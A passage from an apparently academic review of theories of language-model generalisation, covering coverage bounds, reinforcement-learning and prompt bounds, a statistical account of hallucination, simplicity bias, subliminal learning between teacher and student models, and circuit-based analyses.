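For a million models, 10,000 responses, a 1% risk of failure and N = 16, the limit is 0.65%. The formula includes neither the length of the responses nor the largest ratio between the source's probabilities and the model's.

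Chen and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, which also covers infinite classes of models. One part of their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N, so the guarantee improves with the number of attempts, N. The other part accounts for responses too rare to have appeared in the training data, like heads in the coin example. Length can still matter indirectly, if longer responses make the class of models more complex. For one simplified kind of language model, Chen and colleagues replace length with a measure of how many tokens in a response are hard to predict.

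This theory gives no useful bound for a real language model. If we count every possible setting of GPT-2's parameters at 16 bits each and use the 9 million documents of OpenWebText, the upper bound is in the hundreds, though the quantity it bounds is a share and cannot exceed 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of complexity is conservative and expect newer techniques to improve it.

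The theorem also concerns the best-fitting model, which training may not find. In the simplified class, coverage can get worse as responses get longer if the model is trained by plain gradient descent with one pass over the data. Rescaling each update according to its size removes this dependence on length. Chen and colleagues speculate that Adam, the optimiser commonly used for language models, has a similar benefit.

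### When the loss improves and success gets worse

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs. Each graph had a starting node, eight layers of four nodes and a target. Two of the layers each had two nodes that led onwards and the others had one, so there were four valid paths. The training data always used one particular one of these paths, and the transformer had to reproduce it.

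In 90% of the graphs, this path went through odd-numbered nodes in odd-numbered layers and even-numbered nodes in even-numbered layers, wherever there was a choice. In the other 10%, the rule was reversed. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the network to learn. The researchers had first trained it on an equal mixture of these two kinds of graph and a third kind, in which the data used all four paths at random.

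The KL divergence fell throughout the second stage of training. The coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, and success within many attempts worsened with it.

To see how this can happen, suppose that a network has learned both rules but cannot identify which one applies. At first it assigns each path a probability of 50%, and later it assigns 90% to the path for the more common rule. Its KL divergence falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, and its success rate in one attempt rises from 50% to 82%. But its success rate within eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 95.7%, because it now rarely produces the less common path. Minimising the loss is therefore a poor strategy here when the network has repeated attempts. In the experiment too, KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N.

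A second experiment tested the effect of length, using graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. About 5% of the training graphs had two usable nodes in half of their layers and a rule that the network could not learn. A network that guessed at each choice would give the right path a probability of 1/16 in the shortest graphs and 1/4,096 in the longest. These graphs would therefore contribute three times as much to the KL divergence at the longest length as at the shortest, but they could add only about 5 percentage points to the coverage profile at any length. The KL divergence measured at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while coverage did not depend on length.

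Nobody can measure the coverage profile of an ordinary language model directly, because that requires the source's true probabilities. Chen and colleagues instead compare several versions of a model. They pair each version with every other and count how often the other gives a held-out response at least N times as much probability. They choose the version whose highest count is lowest. In the first graph experiment, the version chosen this way did better over repeated attempts than the version with the lowest loss.

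The main theorem assumes that the true source is among the models that training can choose from, which limits how much the theory explains. The first graph experiment shows what can go wrong when a network cannot fit its source. Chen and colleagues prove that, in that case, fitting the data as well as possible can favour a model with worse coverage over one with perfect coverage.

The theory also assumes that the data already contain good responses. If 10% of the source's responses to a type of problem are correct, the guarantee for that problem multiplies the coverage failures by ten. With one correct response in a million, the multiplier is a million, and coverage would have to be almost perfect for the guarantee to be informative.

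### Bounds on accuracy after reinforcement learning

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, directly bound a model's expected accuracy on new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. The model is trained by reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on code.

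Zhu and colleagues used a compression bound, but compressed only the changes that reinforcement learning made to a finished model, Qwen3.5-4B. They trained a large set of changes, then trained a much smaller set to imitate the result. The small set had 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For mathematics, these took up 7,726 bits, or less than 1 KB.

Since a language model picks tokens at random, its accuracy on the training problems is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as a separate input, so that the problem, the random numbers and the parameters together determine the response, and the usual argument applies. With 456,285 mathematics problems, 64 responses to each problem tested and a 5% risk of failure, the margin is 8.6 points. Testing only a sample of 4,096 training problems adds another 2.2 points.

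Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the trained model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. For database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 56%, the trained model's measured accuracy was 64% and the original model's was 4%. Part of the improvement on database queries may have come from learning the required answer format, because an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure.

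These bounds are much tighter than those for pre-training, but they explain less because they treat the original model as given. Its 4 billion parameters add nothing to the length of the description. The same criticism applied to the tightest CIFAR-10 bound, whose prior already contained most of what the network had learned. The bounds show why less than 1 KB of changes did not overfit hundreds of thousands of problems, but not how such a small change could improve accuracy so much. The large improvement from so small a change suggests that much of the ability was already present after pre-training.

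The guarantee also covers only the training distribution. Zhu and colleagues tested each of the four trained models on the other three subjects, and nine of the twelve guarantees exceeded the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped with every other subject, but training on database queries lowered the guarantee for mathematics to 4 points below the original model's accuracy. These twelve guarantees come from labelled test problems in the new subject, and the compression bound could not have predicted these results.

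### Bounds for prompts

A prompt can also be treated as the model that training chooses. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used an automated search to find prompts that made Gemini 2.0 Flash classify online comments as hate speech or not. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigned to each candidate prompt, given a short description of the task.

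The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best bound. The prior gave it a probability of about one in 36 million, or 25 bits. The bound limited the error rate to 46.8%, while the error on test comments was 11.2%. A longer prompt that the search had optimised only for accuracy took 120 bits and had a vacuous bound of 163%.

Madras and colleagues obtained these results with only 150 to 300 examples, but a limit of 46.8% is barely better than guessing between two labels, and they say it is too high to be useful. When they used a task-specific prior, the prompts chosen for their bounds also had the lowest test errors, although the differences were within the margin of error. As with reinforcement learning, the description is short because it leaves out everything the language model has already learned.

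### A statistical explanation of hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use statistical theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They prove that in some cases a base model must produce some hallucinations even if everything in its training text is true.

Their proof turns generation into a yes-or-no question. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and suppose that the source produces only valid ones. Now build a test in which half the examples come from the source and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

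rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ, the measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to the statements the model classifies as valid.

The inequality follows from the two kinds of mistake the model can make on the test. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts is no greater than its chance of generating one of them. If the model rejects a large share of the source's statements, the total probability it gives to the statements it rejects must be within δ of that share. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the remaining probability must go to errors.

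This matters for facts such as birthdays. No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model cannot recognise the right birthday of someone missing from its training text. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes |V|/|E| small. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday from the source would be new. If 20% appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

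A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats its training text. The bound allows this because their δ is large, but both models predict the source's text badly. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training makes δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling those probabilities up or down together would reduce its loss.

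This explains errors in base models, but developers train models further, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how most benchmarks award points. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.4. They recommend changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination.

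The main objection is that the mathematical setting is too simple. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in 2024 for models that generate statements without a prompt. *Innovation* (2026) points out that truth in that version does not depend on meaning, because a statement counts as a fact only if the source could produce it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates a true statement that is not in Wikipedia. The program that learned to carry digits from two-digit sums would be hallucinating when it added five-digit numbers correctly.

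The 2025 version avoids much of this problem. It covers prompts, as well as answers of "I don't know", and V can include true statements that the source never produces. But the bound is informative only when the test is hard, which is much easier to show for birthdays than for a faulty legal argument or a wrong step in a proof. The result is convincing for arbitrary facts that are rare in the training text, but weaker as a general account of why models state falsehoods.

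### The case for statistics without a single theory

Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, also finds the models behind these results "highly stylized" compared with the hallucinations people encounter. But Su gives two arguments for a larger role for statistics.

Su argues first that language models are statistical by nature, because their abilities depend heavily on their training data and their outputs are random. Questions about how much to trust an answer, or how a mixture of training texts affects a model's abilities, are therefore statistical. Su's second argument is that language models will probably remain black boxes. They have up to trillions of parameters, quite different designs and optimisers work well, and developers change them faster than theorists can analyse them. Su compares this to biology, where researchers often use statistics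 to study a system before they understand its mechanism.

Watermarking is one of Su's examples. When a developer watermarks a model's text, the model picks each token using numbers that look random but come from a secret key and the preceding tokens. Anyone with the key can test whether the tokens depend on these numbers, without knowing the model's probabilities or how the network calculated them.

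This is a good argument for using statistics, but it does not show that generalisation bounds explain what language models do. Su mostly means the statistics of measurement and inference, and expects a "mosaic" of methods for separate problems instead of one unifying theory. Su also says that the steady improvement of larger models challenges classical learning theory. The claim that language models will remain black boxes is a forecast, based mainly on theory having lagged behind practice so far.

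### What the critics can still say

Coverage lets statistical theorists answer part of the argument from equal losses, because it can distinguish some models that the loss cannot. Models A and B have the same loss, but their coverage profiles explain why one does better in a single attempt and the other does better in sixteen.

The coverage profile does not distinguish the models in the critics' central example because, like the loss, it is an average over prompts from the source. Two networks that differ only after "abaa", a prompt that breaks the rules of the language, have the same coverage profile for every N.

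The example from in-context learning is more favourable to coverage. On long prompts, Reizinger and colleagues' altered model gives the right answer a probability of 44% instead of 70%. The ratio is only 1.6, so this does not count as a failure for any N of 2 or more. Someone who can check answers loses very little, because the right answer would turn up within ten attempts 99.7% of the time.

But a model could also give the right answer almost no probability on those prompts and so actually lose the ability. If such prompts made up one in a thousand cases, Cov_N would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, whereas the KL divergence would keep growing as the right answer's probability approached zero. Coverage is therefore even less sensitive than the loss to a complete failure on rare prompts.

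Theorists can avoid this by choosing which prompts to average over, as Zhu and colleagues did with mathematics problems, but that doesn't explain the pre-trained model's abilities. The training method also becomes part of the explanation again, because in Chen and colleagues' analysis the way gradient descent scales its updates can determine whether coverage is good.

The work on hallucination is a clearer success for statistical theory. Reizinger and colleagues' argument concerns differences between models, but all well-calibrated base models tend to hallucinate about rare, arbitrary facts, so a common cause can explain this tendency. Because the explanation does not depend on the architecture or the optimiser, it cannot explain why one base model might invent more birthdays than another trained on the same text.

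## 2024 to 2026: explanations from what training favours

To explain why two models trained on the same text behave differently, researchers need to know which solutions their architecture and training method favour. Reizinger and colleagues called for an account of these preferences in 2024 but could not yet use one to make predictions. The main proposal since then has been that training favours simple solutions. Other experiments suggest that a model's starting parameters also affect what it learns.

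### Rule extrapolation in six languages

The original experiment on rule extrapolation used one architecture and one artificial language. Mészáros and colleagues compared five architectures on six languages, each defined by two rules. Every test prompt broke one rule, and a completion counted as correct if the whole sequence satisfied the other. Each score is the average of the best scores reached in five training runs. "Chance" is the score for choosing every token at random. The xLSTM is an extended LSTM.

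| Rule still possible to satisfy | Broken rule | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50.0% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 44.5% |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| Equal a's and b's | a's before b's | 15.4% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Round brackets paired and nested | 12.7% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
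| Equal a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 12.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 98.0% |

The fifth architecture, a simple linear model, could not learn any of the languages. The transformer did best or nearly best on the four languages that require matching symbols. It did worse than chance on the two that require an even number of a's, and larger transformers were not meaningfully better. These two are the simplest of the six by the usual classification, because a machine with a small, fixed memory can recognise them.

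Unfamiliar prompts explain only part of this failure. After valid prompts in the first language, the transformer produced an even number of a's only 39.3% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the LSTM. Their losses were almost the same, at 0.277 and 0.276. The loss barely reflects the failure because the rule affects only where a sequence may end. A model that ignored the rule would give the end marker about half its proper probability, which adds about 0.69 nats to the loss for each sequence. Averaged over 257 positions, that is less than 0.003 nats, smaller than the variation between runs.

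In the language with equal numbers of a's and b's, a network that added missing b's but never a's could score at most 62.9%. The transformers averaged 65.7%, so at least some of them must have added a's too.

The ranking of architectures also depends on how researchers generate the completions. The scores in the table come from always taking the most likely next token. When Mészáros and colleagues sampled from the models' probabilities instead, the LSTM appeared to do best overall.

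Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, ran related tests on 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The models learned an artificial grammar, either through fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt. The researchers measured how often a model gave a valid string a lower loss than an invalid string one edit away. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, the valid string had the lower loss more than 99% of the time for every model. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the averages for different model families ranged from 59% to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

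They also tested the models on five other languages, made by changing between one and five rules of the grammar. Both ways of learning worked well only on the nearest language. Nothing in the original strings indicates which rules will change, so even a model that had learned the grammar perfectly could do badly on the distant languages.

Ghosh and colleagues then compared the biases of the two ways of learning by checking whether the same strings were hard to predict with both. The two sets of losses were positively correlated, but the correlation tended to weaken as the models learned the language better. Learning from the prompt also depended on the language's tokens, and it worked worst with those that were rare in pre-training. The same network can therefore favour different solutions depending on how it learns and which tokens it is given, so "the inductive bias of transformers" is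 too coarse a description to predict much.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, applies to data as well as to models. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most one string in 512 has a program that is 10 or more bits shorter than the string.

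A training method has a simplicity bias if it tends to reach low-complexity solutions among those that fit the data equally well. Some bias is essential for learning. According to one of the "no free lunch" theorems, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, reply that almost all of those labellings are incompressible, while real data are highly compressible. A learner that prefers simple solutions can therefore do well on many real problems. Wilson co-wrote the paper, so critics of statistical theory are not the only people interested in inductive bias.

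### Predicting what training will find

A convincing test of this idea has to vary the strength of the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) for functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The frequencies form a prior over functions before any training. They estimated each function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

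Networks with random parameters produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. This bias was weaker when the parameters were more widely spread, so the researchers could adjust it. They trained networks on half of the inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other half. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit each training set perfectly, and one chosen at random would do no better than guessing on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, networks with the stronger bias made significantly fewer errors than networks with the weaker bias. Both did badly when the target function was very complex.

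Even under the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions with a complexity of 100 are together about 65,000 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20, and training will usually produce a complicated one.

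Mingard and colleagues used the measured prior to predict the results of training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m training examples. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs would fit them all only about once in 850 attempts. The predicted chance that training ends at a function of complexity K is then proportional to

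prior probability of complexity K × (1 − ε_K)^m,

where ε_K is the typical error of the most accurate functions with that complexity. The predictions captured the main trends in 1,000 training runs, for several target functions and sizes of training set.

This is the kind of prior that Reizinger and colleagues argue is needed, because it describes which of many perfect fits a network will reach. But calculating ε_K requires knowing the target function, and the result predicts only how complex the learned function will be, not the network's answer to a particular input.

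On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, a wider spread of starting parameters also led to more errors, but the researchers could not calculate the full prediction for networks of that size. The calculation is far harder for a language model, because random parameters almost never produce a model of English. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

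### Simplicity bias in language models

Goldblum and colleagues tested language models directly, using sequences of numbers instead of ordinary text. They generated each sequence from a short formula, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produced it. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The version with 175 billion parameters gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

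GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested GPT-2 networks with random parameters. These favoured simple sequences too, but in that test "simple" meant repeating a short pattern of two tokens, which is very different from following simple rules. The preference was also stronger in the pre-trained GPT-2, so some of it came from the data.

Mészáros and colleagues looked for simplicity bias in a transformer as it trained on sequences of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The transformer first gave more probability to any sequence with its a's before its b's, and later only to those that also had equal numbers of each. They argue that it learned the simpler rule first. However, they did not measure the complexity of either rule, and their plots show a single run. The order of learning is also not enough to predict what the network will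 do with a prompt that puts a b before an a, because such a prompt breaks the rule it learned first.

Mészáros and colleagues propose an ideal predictor that gives each way of continuing text a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute this predictor. They conjecture that models closer to it would be better at rule extrapolation, but leave testing this to later work.

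### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An experiment published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 provides evidence that starting parameters matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. The researchers instruct a language model, called the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

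Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and did not find it between independently initialised models. A bound on the loss for new lists of numbers could not explain the effect, because the effect appears in answers to questions about animals, which those lists do not contain.

A toy model shows how a shared starting point can produce it. Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter, w, and two fixed connections that make its number output and its animal output both equal to w. Raising the teacher's animal output from 1 to 1.5 also raises its number output to 1.5. A student with the same connections that learns to match the number output also raises its animal output to 1.5. If the student's animal output were −w instead, the same training would lower it from −1 to −1.5.

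Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. If teacher and student start from the same parameters and the teacher has changed only slightly, one small step of training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs cannot move it away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the training uses. To see why, let Δ be the teacher's change and let the matrix J contain the slope of each output with respect to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step with learning rate η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

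Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a similar single-step case, in which the shared starting point matters because it makes J the same for both models.

The theorem does not determine how large the effect will be. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result that guarantees nothing about later steps, once the models have moved far from where they started. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the alignment lasted over many steps in an MNIST digit experiment, but this does not show that it would last in language models.

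### How much the starting point matters

The theorem explains why sharing a starting point should help, but does not show that it is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small Pythia models, mostly with 160 million parameters. They varied the random parameters before pre-training and the order of the training text. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among those students only.

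| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is well above chance, so the effect does not require a shared starting point. Sharing one greatly strengthens the effect, but most of the advantage requires the teacher and student to share the finished pre-trained model from which the student is fine-tuned. In a second model family, OLMo, sharing initial parameters helped no more than sharing the training text. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its lists of numbers, sharing the pre-trained model gave no consistent advantage.

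The effect also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues used LoRA and varied the width of its thin matrices. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at width 2, 50.4% at width 32 and 22.0% at width 256. The figure at width 32 was 12.9% when the test left out the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

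*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from training all the parameters of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Plain gradient descent, which the theorem assumes, did not produce the effect either, but the optimiser Adam did so reliably. Tang and colleagues did obtain the effect with plain gradient descent on all the parameters of Pythia-160M, using a much higher learning rate. These results may be compatible, since the models and settings differ, but they show that the theorem alone is not enough to predict when the effect will be noticeable.

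The comparison of optimisers also supports Reizinger and colleagues. Students trained with plain gradient descent reached a similarly low training loss but did not acquire the preference. The optimiser thus affected the behaviour of language models of practical size in a way that was not visible in the training loss.

Hadley and Gultepe (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026) tested whether the link between numbers and animals is an accident of the parameters, as in the toy model, or reflects associations learned from text. They added the same random noise to the parameters of teacher and student. Noise should weaken the change in preference if the link comes from learned associations, but strengthen it if the link is accidental, because noise adds accidental connections. With noise, the change became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

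Accidental connections cannot easily explain transfer between models that share neither their initial parameters nor their training data. Tang and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the lists with independent random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so the mechanism probably varies between models. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier researchers removed most of the effect by ignoring the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

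### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. That constant hardly matters for very long data, but a rule about a's and b's may be much shorter than the translator, so the choice of language can decide which of two rules is simpler.

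The even-number rule shows how this can make the theory compatible with any result. If the transformer had followed the rule, simplicity could have explained its success, since tracking whether a count is even takes one bit of memory. When it failed, Mészáros and colleagues pointed to earlier evidence that transformers struggle with this calculation. That evidence dates from 2023, so they could have predicted the failure, but they called the result surprising.

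The studies of simplicity bias measure simplicity in different ways. Mingard and colleagues compressed lists of outputs for small functions but estimated the density of boundaries between classes for images. Goldblum and colleagues used the length of formulas for GPT-3 and the length of repeated patterns for random networks. It would be better to measure simplicity in a language chosen in advance to suit the architecture. RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP language, is one candidate. The choice of language matters because, as Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge, a transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input and cannot carry out many algorithms that have short programs.

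Results from artificial languages may also fail to carry over to real text. Mészáros and colleagues accept that rule extrapolation may be hard to demonstrate in natural language. Ghosh and colleagues found that learning from a prompt changed when they kept the grammar and replaced only its tokens, which is a more specific reason for caution.

### What a successful prediction would look like

An explanation based on inductive bias would be convincing if researchers fixed their measure of simplicity, used it to predict how a model would respond to a kind of prompt that its training data do not settle, and only then trained the model. For the language of a's and b's, they would predict each architecture's score and which prompts it would complete correctly. For language models, they could take two pre-training methods that reach the same loss and predict which model will adapt better to a new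 task, and by how much.

Some existing results meet part of this standard. Mingard and colleagues made quantitative predictions from a bias they had measured separately, but only for functions with 128 possible inputs. Hadley and Gultepe's hypothesis implied that noise would strengthen subliminal learning, but not by how much. Noise did strengthen it in both models they tested.

The most accurate forecasts for language models come from Tang and colleagues, who took versions of a model from different points in its pre-training and used each as both teacher and student. They gave each version one number for how well it passes on a preference and another for how well it acquires one. Multiplying the teacher's first number by the student's second, with a correction for how close together the two versions were in training, predicted 90% to 97% of the variation in transfer between pairs left out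 of the calculation. But they had to estimate these numbers from other pairs of the same versions, and the theory of simplicity bias does not predict them. No comparable forecast seems to exist for how a full-sized language model will handle a new kind of prompt.

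## 2025 to 2026: explanations from the inside of the model

The lookup table and the carrying program give the same answer to every two-digit sum, but reading their code would show which one could add longer numbers. Some researchers want to explain language models in the same way, by finding out what computation a model performs. In *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should prioritise finding out which algorithms language models learn and how they combine them.

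### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a network that produces a particular behaviour. To test whether they have found one, researchers change a value inside the network and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

Unlike the lookup table, the carrying program stores a carry that can be replaced. Given 27 + 15, the program adds 7 and 5, writes down 2 and stores a carry of 1. It then adds 2, 1 and the carry, and outputs 42. Given 21 + 15, it stores a carry of 0. If the program works as described, it will output 32 when someone runs it on 27 + 15 but replaces the stored carry with the one from 21 + 15.

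This causal intervention gives stronger evidence than a linear probe, which might detect the carry in a network that stores it but never uses it.

### Learning a rule or a shortcut

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) used interventions to find out how networks solve a simple puzzle. Each prompt has a three-word example followed by two new words. After "red cup red sky pen", the answer is "sky", because the example follows the pattern ABA. After "red cup cup sky pen", the pattern is ABB and the answer is "pen". The real prompts used arbitrary tokens, newly drawn each time.

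The researchers trained networks with the GPT-2 Small architecture on this task. In a trained network, they found components in an early layer that link the third word to its earlier copy. Their output depends on the pattern and hardly at all on the words. Later layers use this output to select one of the two new words.

To measure how far a network relied on such a representation, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activations and added the ABB average. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the other pattern's answer. These are the flip rates when accuracy on the task first reached 95%.

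| Words in the vocabulary | Patterns in the training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

All these networks solved new puzzles of the familiar kind, but those trained on less varied data mostly did so without the abstract representation. With the smallest vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the network had mastered the task. A network can therefore change its method while its accuracy stays high.

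Li and Webb also varied how strongly each word predicted its role. At 100% bias, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then use a shortcut, copying the first new word if the third word was an A-word and the second new word otherwise. Accuracy on familiar prompts stayed near 100% at every level of bias, but the flip rate fell from 98% with no bias to almost zero at 100% bias.

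The researchers then swapped the roles of the two groups of words, which made the shortcut give the wrong answer every time, while comparing the words within the example still worked. Networks trained with 100 words and full bias failed the swapped test, although they did as well as the others on familiar prompts. Networks with a large vocabulary passed at every level of bias.

A network could pass the test without comparing the words. It could copy whichever new word belongs to the same group as the third word, and this shortcut would still work after the swap because both words change roles together. The intervention is useful because more than one method can produce accurate answers, even on unfamiliar prompts.

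Li and Webb conclude that these mechanisms develop because of varied data, not the architecture. With 10,000 words, even a plain network without attention, which transformers use to relate tokens to one another, had a flip rate of 100%. But with 50 words, a small two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% when it mastered the task, while the standard twelve-layer one had a rate of 0%. So the network's size made a large difference when the data allowed either method. This fits the rule-extrapolation experiments, in which architectures trained on the same text scored very differently on prompts the text did not cover.

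### One method or several

A model that has learned to add should use much the same circuit for short and long numbers. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measurement. For each connection e in the network,

c(e) = average performance measure without e − average performance measure with e.

The full list of these values is the model's "soft circuit" for a task. Sun divides the task into subtasks, ranks the connections by c(e) for each subtask, and calculates the correlation between the rankings for each pair of subtasks. Circuit stability is the average of these correlations, or the lowest such average if there are several ways to divide the task.

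Sun applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, using sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each. The 64 combinations of lengths fell into about five groups with similar circuits. Sums with a longer first number belonged to a different group from sums with a longer second number, and accuracy differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20%. A general method of addition would not produce these differences, because the order of the numbers does not affect the answer.

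In a second study, the model phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions. It used different circuits for "not True" and "not (True)", although the brackets don't change the answer, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. For example, "not True and False" is false, but "not (True and False)" is true. The circuits differed here too, but the model stayed accurate. A change of circuit can therefore be a sign of either failure or success, and telling which requires already understanding the task.

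Sun also found that asking two larger models to reason step by step made them more accurate on a test of sports knowledge and made their circuits more stable. The subtasks here were random fifths of the same dataset, so, as Sun acknowledges, stability mostly measures how much the circuit varies from sample to sample. All three studies compare circuits with accuracy on the same tasks, so they do not yet show that stability can predict success on untested tasks.

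### Similar predictions, different representations

The argument from equal losses also applies to a model's internal representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) and have another vector g(y) for each possible output y. The probability of y is proportional to

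exp( f(x) · g(y) ).

The last step of a language model has this form, with y as the next token. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, each model's representations are a linear transformation of the other's. Linear probes can then extract the same information from both models.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that this fails when the probabilities are only almost the same. A model could have its output vectors arranged around a circle, with each input's vector pointing closest to the vector for the right output. A second model could have the same outputs in a different order. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more certain, until each gives the right output a probability of nearly 100%. Their predictions are then almost identical, but the orders around the circle differ as much as before. In a simulation,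 the KL divergence between two such models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors got longer, while a measure of how much their representations differed stayed above 0.999 out of 1.

The KL divergence misses the difference because it gives almost no weight to unlikely outputs. Two models may both assign a 99.9% probability to "truck" for the same photograph, while one ranks "car" second and the other ranks "horse" second.

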